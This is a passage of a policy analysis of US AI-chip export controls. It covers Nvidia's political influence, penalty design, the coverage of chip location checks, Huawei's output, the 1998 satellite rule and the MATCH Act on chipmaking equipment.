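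Even if a major chipmaker received a small fine, it would be hard to tell whether it had been given special treatment, because past penalties vary so much. Seagate, which makes hard drives, paid $300 million in 2023, or 27% of the value of its $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei (Claims Journal, 2025). Bosch agreed to pay half the value of its $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026). Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments, even though it is also one of a few companies that make advanced chipmaking equipment. At Seagate's rate, TSMC would owe about $136 million for $500 million of illegal sales, even without special treatment.

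In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. A threat to halt some of TSMC's sales is much more credible than a threat to halt all of them, because Nvidia, AMD and Google can still get their chips.

### The defence bills of 2025 and 2026

The clearest sign of influence over the rules came in 2025, when Congress dropped the Gain AI Act after Nvidia lobbied against it. The Act would have given American buyers priority for chips. The White House backed Nvidia's campaign, according to Eastland. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the Act, later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang had told reporters in 2025 that the Act was "detrimental" to the United States. When Banks questioned him in December 2026, Huang said he didn't recall this or know the details of the Act,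 and that the best chips should go to American companies.

That sequence doesn't show how much difference the lobbying made. The White House may have opposed the Act because Nvidia persuaded it, or because the Act conflicted with the administration's trade policy. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need to know what officials thought before Nvidia contacted them and whether the company gave them new evidence.

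By contrast, the defence package that congressional leaders agreed on in December 2026 would include both the Chip Security Act and Banks's AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips elsewhere. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

Nvidia dominated AI chip design in both years, so its market share can't explain the change. Nvidia had lost a lot of political support over Megaspeed, and Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The company also had less revenue at stake, since it had already told investors to expect none from China. The comparison suggests that a dominant producer can help block a rule that the White House also opposes, but may not be able to block one alone.

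Makers of chipmaking equipment got a small concession. The original version of the Match Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but the revised version allows it with US permission. ASML has no real competitor in the most advanced lithography, so this could be another case of producer influence. It may also be a reasonable way to protect relations with the Netherlands, whose government also controls ASML's exports.

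### Huang's reinstatement and the inquiries

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 during the Megaspeed controversy, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had called the board to urge it to bring him back (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Eastland writes that Trump, a close ally, helped arrange Huang's return. The administration was therefore supporting the head of a company whose customers its own agencies were investigating.

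The White House had an obvious economic reason to want Nvidia to be stable. Big technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, many of them full of Nvidia's chips. Between its October peak and 3 December, Nvidia lost more than $2 trillion in market value, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia had also given $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project. Concern for the economy, personal loyalty and the donation could each explain the phone call, so we can't tell from the call alone which mattered.

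The government also has a direct financial interest in some of Nvidia's exports. When Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, he said that 25% of the proceeds would go to the United States. On $10 billion of sales, the government would receive $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's annual budget. The arrangement may not have raised much money, because Nvidia has stopped these sales, but under it a strict decision by BIS could reduce the government's income.

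So far, political support hasn't stopped the investigations. In a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) made an unusual comment on an open investigation to correct reports about Megaspeed that it considered inaccurate. Commerce had flagged Megaspeed through its own monitoring in 2024, and BIS agents inspected the company's site with Singaporean police in June 2025, according to BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. BIS therefore wasn't relying entirely on Nvidia, though it needed Nvidia's sales records. The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia. A person familiar with the matter told NPR, in a report carried by KIOS, that Nvidia was cooperating and was not a target.

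Congress has been more openly critical. Two House committees questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, two days before his Senate hearing. Senator Tim Scott said the Senate Banking Committee would require Nvidia to preserve its records. The House Intelligence Committee asked Huang to appear at a classified session on 9 December. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify privately to the Senate committee on 17 December. His testimony may be the most relevant to producer leverage, since lawmakers want to know how the administration made its chip export decisions.

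### Nvidia's defence

Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the law. In his opening statement, quoted in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting or would divert them to China. He also said chips are hard to track through server makers, data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia barred Megaspeed well before the public scandal, and nobody has charged Nvidia with a violation.

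These points deserve some weight. But Huang was describing what Nvidia believed, and a seller that asks few questions can honestly believe something false. After questioning Nvidia's general counsel, Representative Brian Mast said the company probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker. Internal records of what Nvidia's staff suspected, and when, would be better evidence than Huang's or Mast's description.

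Nvidia also argues that broad limits on American chips help foreign rivals. CSIS makes a similar argument about built-in controls, which it thinks could let suppliers in Europe or Israel present themselves as more neutral. It points out that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because of concerns about US control through the software. China has also used earlier export controls to justify investing in its own chip companies.

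This is a legitimate policy argument, and officials could reach the same view without any lobbying. It is weaker in the short term because buyers have few other suppliers. Huawei's output is still small, and a new European or Israeli designer would probably need TSMC to make its chips. The argument is also much stronger against remote off-switches than against site audits, which add nothing to the chip.

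### Ways to reduce the leverage

Outside testing would make regulators less dependent on what producers tell them. CSIS recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, lead an independent feasibility review before the government requires any controls in chips. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, advises regulators to learn enough about an industry to assess its claims independently, and to encourage competition between the firms they regulate. EPA had its own laboratory, so it could test Honda's engine. A public trial of location checks could give BIS similar evidence.

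A rule could also require any company that asks for more time to hand over its test data, including failed results. The 1970 Act put the burden of proof on the car makers, but EPA lost in court because it couldn't support its own predictions. Shifting the burden therefore helps only if the regulator has experts who can evaluate what the company submits.

If Gerard and Lave are right, a deadline that takes effect automatically unless legislators change it is more credible than one the agency can postpone. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act falls in between, because Commerce could waive requirements but would have to notify Congress first. A stronger version would limit each waiver to, say, six months and require Congress to approve a second one.

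The deadline also has to be realistic. A commentary in *Technology Forcing* (1990) warns that when a rule is too strict, firms can count on someone to relieve them of it. The D.C. Circuit thought a limited exception could make a strict rule easier to uphold. Ruckelshaus's compromise is a useful model because his interim limits required the companies to keep improving their cars during the extra year. If Nvidia needed more time for a location check, Commerce could require extra site audits until the check was ready.

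Graduated penalties give a regulator an option between a warning and a shutdown. In 1977 Congress created one for heavy vehicles and engines. A maker can keep selling an engine that misses a new limit if it pays a penalty on each one. EPA raises the penalty over time and sets it high enough that companies that meet the limit no longer lose out to those that don't, which was the problem Ford faced.

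A similar penalty for chips might start at $500 each and rise by $500 every three months. At first it would be less than 2% of the price of a $30,000 chip, so customers could still get them. On a million chips it would cost the designer $500 million, far more than the estimated cost of a firmware update. Officials would be far more likely to collect that money than to ban Nvidia's sales.

BIS already uses some intermediate penalties. It fined Applied Materials and also imposed a three-year export ban, which is suspended as long as the company pays the fine and completes two compliance audits, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. However, a suspended ban is a credible threat only if the government seems willing to enforce it. For a company as important as Nvidia, a ban on one product or on sales to one region would be more believable.

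Rewards for informants could uncover what outside tests miss, such as an instruction to ignore a suspicious order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of the Applied Materials fine would have been $25 million to $76 million. Large rewards may be especially useful in a concentrated industry, where an engineer who reports one chip designer has few others to work for. They would also encourage some weak or false reports, so BIS would need enough investigators to check them.

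## Whether buyers and producers move beyond the rule

A rule could work perfectly on every chip it applies to and still miss much of the computing power that matters. Its coverage is the share of relevant computing power that it reaches:

coverage = computing power of covered chips ÷ all relevant computing power

Coverage can be much lower than the market share of the regulated firms. If those firms designed 90% of new computing power and exported half of it, a rule that applied only to exports would cover 45%. It would also miss every chip they sold before it took effect.

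Which chips belong in the total depends on the rule's aim. A chip that Huawei makes and sells in Shenzhen has not been diverted, so it doesn't count for a rule against smuggling. It does count for a treaty that limits training runs, because a developer could use it to break the limit.

### How long older chips hold coverage down

Suppose that from a certain date 90% of new computing power has the required feature, and that no existing chip has it. Each year owners retire a fraction r of the computing power in use and buy enough to make the total grow by a fraction g. After n years, coverage is:

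C = 0.9 × (1 − k<sup>n</sup>), where k = (1 − r)/(1 + g)

Here k<sup>n</sup> is the share of computing power still in chips from before the rule. The table shows three cases.

| Years after the rule | No growth, 10% retired a year | No growth, 20% retired a year | Total doubles each year, 10% retired a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 32% | 72% |
| 4 | 31% | 53% | 86% |
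| 8 | 51% | 75% | 90% |

How quickly a new chip feature becomes widespread depends much more on growth in computing power than on the retirement of old chips. Ansari cites an estimate of four years, which is reasonable if the industry keeps doubling its computing power but far too optimistic if growth stops.

The uncovered amount can also grow while coverage is high. If the total starts at 100 units and doubles every year, it reaches 1,600 after four years. About 66 of those units are in old chips and another 153 are in new chips without the feature. Coverage is then 86%, but the uncovered amount has more than doubled, to 219 units. For a treaty, the absolute amount may matter more than the percentage, because a developer needs only enough uncovered chips for one forbidden training run.

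A firmware update could raise coverage much faster. If owners of half the old computing power installed one in the first year, coverage in the slowest case would be 54% instead of 9%. But smugglers would not install it, so the chips already diverted to China would stay outside the rule.

Older chips become less important as newer ones get faster. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. A million H100s left over from 2023 would equal about 4% of that year's output. They might still be worth more to a smuggler than their speed suggests, because they would lack the required safety feature.

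### Huawei's output

Buyers could also avoid the rule by choosing Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's number, but Huawei's chips are much slower, so their combined computing power would equal only 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share would be only 6%. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also estimates about 4% for 2026, using a deliberately generous figure of two million Huawei chips.

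A rule that covered all of Nvidia's new chips and none of Huawei's would apply to 80% of the two companies' combined output by chip count and 96% by computing power. Computing power is the better measure for a limit on training, although it somewhat overstates Nvidia's lead on tasks limited by memory speed.

Huawei can't easily expand to serve buyers who dislike American rules. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies are only starting to make in quantity. About 510,000 of its 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei's software is also less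 mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, then went back to Nvidia's chips.

Inside China, by contrast, Nvidia has lost much of its market share. It had about 90% of the market for AI computing before the export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and 55% in 2025, according to Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor*. In the first half of 2026 it had 34% of shipments and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC reported in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

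These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own account. Jensen Huang has said that in China "we have now dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months. IDC did not specify the models or whether it included smuggled chips. Eastland reports that Nvidia also earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, so "zero" can't describe all its sales.

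Nvidia's decline in China is weak evidence of how buyers would respond to required safety features, because no such requirement was in force. US export limits cut the supply of its chips, and Beijing promoted domestic ones. Many Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. A Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and similar documents found projects worth over $3.2 billion tied to restricted Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). The total includes plans as well as finished installations, so it overstates what has arrived.

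### China's questions about back doors

The closest test of how buyers react to tracking came in July 2025. The United States had just agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip weakened to comply with export rules. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and hand over supporting documents. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and a claim by unnamed US experts that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology was already mature.

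Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. In January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly blocked the more powerful H200, just after Washington had approved its export. Nvidia had expected more than a million orders. Officials called in technology companies and told them, without giving a reason, to avoid the chip unless they really needed it, according to Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer*, which relays a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources.

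The Chip Security Act was only a bill in July 2025, but that was enough to give Beijing an argument against American chips. It is much less clear that the bill changed Beijing's policy, because China had wanted to replace foreign chips for years and a security complaint is a convenient way to favour Huawei. In July 2026, the Chinese embassy objected to the chip bills over "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

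China's refusal also does little harm to a rule meant to keep chips out of China. The buyers that matter for the rule's coverage are in places like Malaysia, India and the Gulf states. If a large buyer there switched suppliers and cited the location check as its reason, that would be much better evidence that the rule drives buyers away, but there seems to be no documented case yet.

### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

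Large cloud companies might escape a rule by designing their own chips. Google and Amazon already do this on a large scale, and the computing power shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled in one quarter of 2026. In China, Baptista and Pan attribute 7% of shipments in the first half of 2026 to Alibaba's chip unit and 4% to Baidu's, which comes to roughly 220,000 chips.

Whether these chips reduce coverage depends on the wording of the rule. A rule that applies when a designer sells a chip would not cover a chip that Google makes for itself. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act applies when a chip is exported, so it could cover a TPU that Google sends to its own data centre in Finland. A rule limited to graphics processors would leave a larger gap, since other kinds of AI chip made up just over half of China's shipments in the first half of 2026.

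Verification gets harder when cloud companies design their own chips, even if coverage doesn't fall. When Nvidia sells to a cloud company, the two firms have separate records that an auditor can compare. When Google designs, exports and operates a chip, most of the records belong to Google. For a second source, an auditor would need production counts from TSMC or Broadcom. Relying on Google's records is probably acceptable for a smuggling rule, because Google has little reason to smuggle its own chips, but not for a treaty that limits how Google uses them.

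### The satellite export rule of 1998

Opponents of the chip bills often cite an older case in which buyers did turn to foreign suppliers. In the 1990s two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. Congress responded in 1998 by classifying commercial communications satellites as munitions. From March 1999, companies needed a State Department licence to export a satellite or most of its parts, even to an ally.

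Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the change, now argues in Townhall that it backfired. Foreign manufacturers built supply chains without American parts and advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free", a reference to the munitions rules. The French company that is now Thales Alenia Space made the best-known ones and sold some to Chinese operators for launch on Chinese rockets.

By most industry counts, which differ in what they include, American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market fell from about two-thirds or more before 1999 to between a quarter and a half in the following decade. How much of that fall the rule caused is disputed. In a 2007 survey by the US Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies blamed export controls for about $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or nearly $600 million a year. World revenue from making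 satellites was then roughly $10 billion a year, so these lost sales would explain about six percentage points of a fall of 20 or more.

The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, later estimated a loss of $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year. That is close to the loss one would calculate by attributing a full 20-point fall to the rule. The survey's estimate may be too low, because companies can't count orders they were never invited to bid on. But the trade group's figure attributes little of the loss to other causes, such as the telecoms crash of 2001 and stronger European competitors. The rule probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but not all of it.

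The case is a fair warning about strict licensing but a weaker one about location checks, because satellite buyers could turn to capable European suppliers, while buyers of advanced AI chips currently have far fewer alternatives. The "ITAR-free" satellites were also less independent of American parts than advertised. Aeroflex, an American parts maker, settled charges in 2013 over unlicensed exports of controlled components, some of which had ended up in those satellites, and Thales then dropped the product line.

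Tiahrt also notes that correcting the satellite rule took nearly 15 years and another act of Congress. The Chip Security Act's competitiveness waiver would let the Commerce Department react sooner if foreign customers started to leave.

### Selling verified chips to more countries

Supporters of a mandate reply that verification could increase sales, because Washington might approve exports it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a designer loses 50,000 of its million foreign sales because of a location check, but the check also leads Commerce to license 80,000 more chips for countries it had considered too risky. The designer gains 30,000 sales overall, and the mandate covers all the newly licensed chips.

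*The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly argues that restricting access to AI in general will push users towards smugglers and unmonitored suppliers unless they have a lawful alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud. Its evidence is mostly about people evading bans, which supports offering an alternative but is weaker evidence of how many users would accept it.

The H200 chip is a partial test of whether stricter verification can be exchanged for wider access. The US government allowed sales to China on condition that a US laboratory tested the chips and that sellers checked their customers, but China then kept the chips out. Such a bargain therefore needs the agreement of the buyer's government as well as the seller's.

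### Controlling the machines that make chips

The chip rules work partly because China can't make enough good chips itself. That shortage depends on controls on chipmaking machines, whose supply is even more concentrated. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and come only from ASML. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and their leading suppliers are ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies these three companies as main targets of the MATCH Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to put in the defence bill.

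The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and it restricted the best DUV machines in 2023. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, therefore prints fine features by exposing each wafer several times with DUV machines. Only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

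The Senate version of the Act, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), would extend the controls in stages:

1. Within 60 days, US officials list the "chokepoint" equipment that China and other countries of concern can't make well enough, or in sufficient volume to meet 75% of their own demand.
2. They ask the allied countries that make such equipment to block its sale to countries of concern, with an exception for existing foreign-owned factories there.
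3. After 150 days, or 240 with a one-time extension, they certify whether each ally has done so.
4. If an ally has refused and diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies US controls to that ally's exports directly.

The last step relies on the machines' American content. The bill would let the US government claim authority over a foreign machine with any US parts, or with chips presumed to be made with US technology. A Dutch or Japanese company could avoid this only by redesigning its machines without that content, which gives it the same incentive that led to "ITAR-free" satellites.

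New sales are only part of the problem. By one estimate, Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, and these machines need regular maintenance. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in the restricted factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls a major gap. The revised bill would require US permission for this servicing.

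Equipment controls can also weaken the dependence on foreign tools that makes them effective. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies made less than 10% of chipmaking-tool sales in their home market in 2021 and more than 25% in 2026. A wider ban would give them more customers and reduce the revenue that ASML and others spend on research. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines, a Chinese rival would hire its local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Most of the tools Chinese companies sell are simpler than EUV machines, though, so their rising share doesn't show that China is close to replacing ASML's most important products.

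### Whether time is running out

Ansari argues that hardware rules are workable only while a few companies control advanced chipmaking, and that this period is ending. The reasoning is sound, since a US mandate can't cover chips made without American technology, but the evidence on timing is weaker. Ansari describes manufacturing as it was in 2023 and cites conflicting views of China's progress, from "years if not decades" behind to near parity with recent Western designs, without estimating when the period might end.

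Epoch AI's production estimates suggest otherwise for the next few years. Huawei is gaining quickly inside China, but its share of world computing power is small and could shrink by 2028. Ansari's political argument may be stronger. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues, which found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's innovation, so governments could shorten the period by using their advantage too aggressively.

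The urgency depends on the feature. A location check that runs on existing firmware could be in use within a year or two, well before Huawei could supply much of the world. Ansari cites an estimate that trustworthy metering or a tamper-resistant off-switch would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so if work began in January 2027, these features would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. By then China may have far more memory, better tools and Huawei's first chips with stacked layers of circuitry, and Epoch AI's forecast extends only to 2030. A government that expects to need the slower features for a treaty would therefore have to pay for the research now, before it knows whether a treaty is possible.
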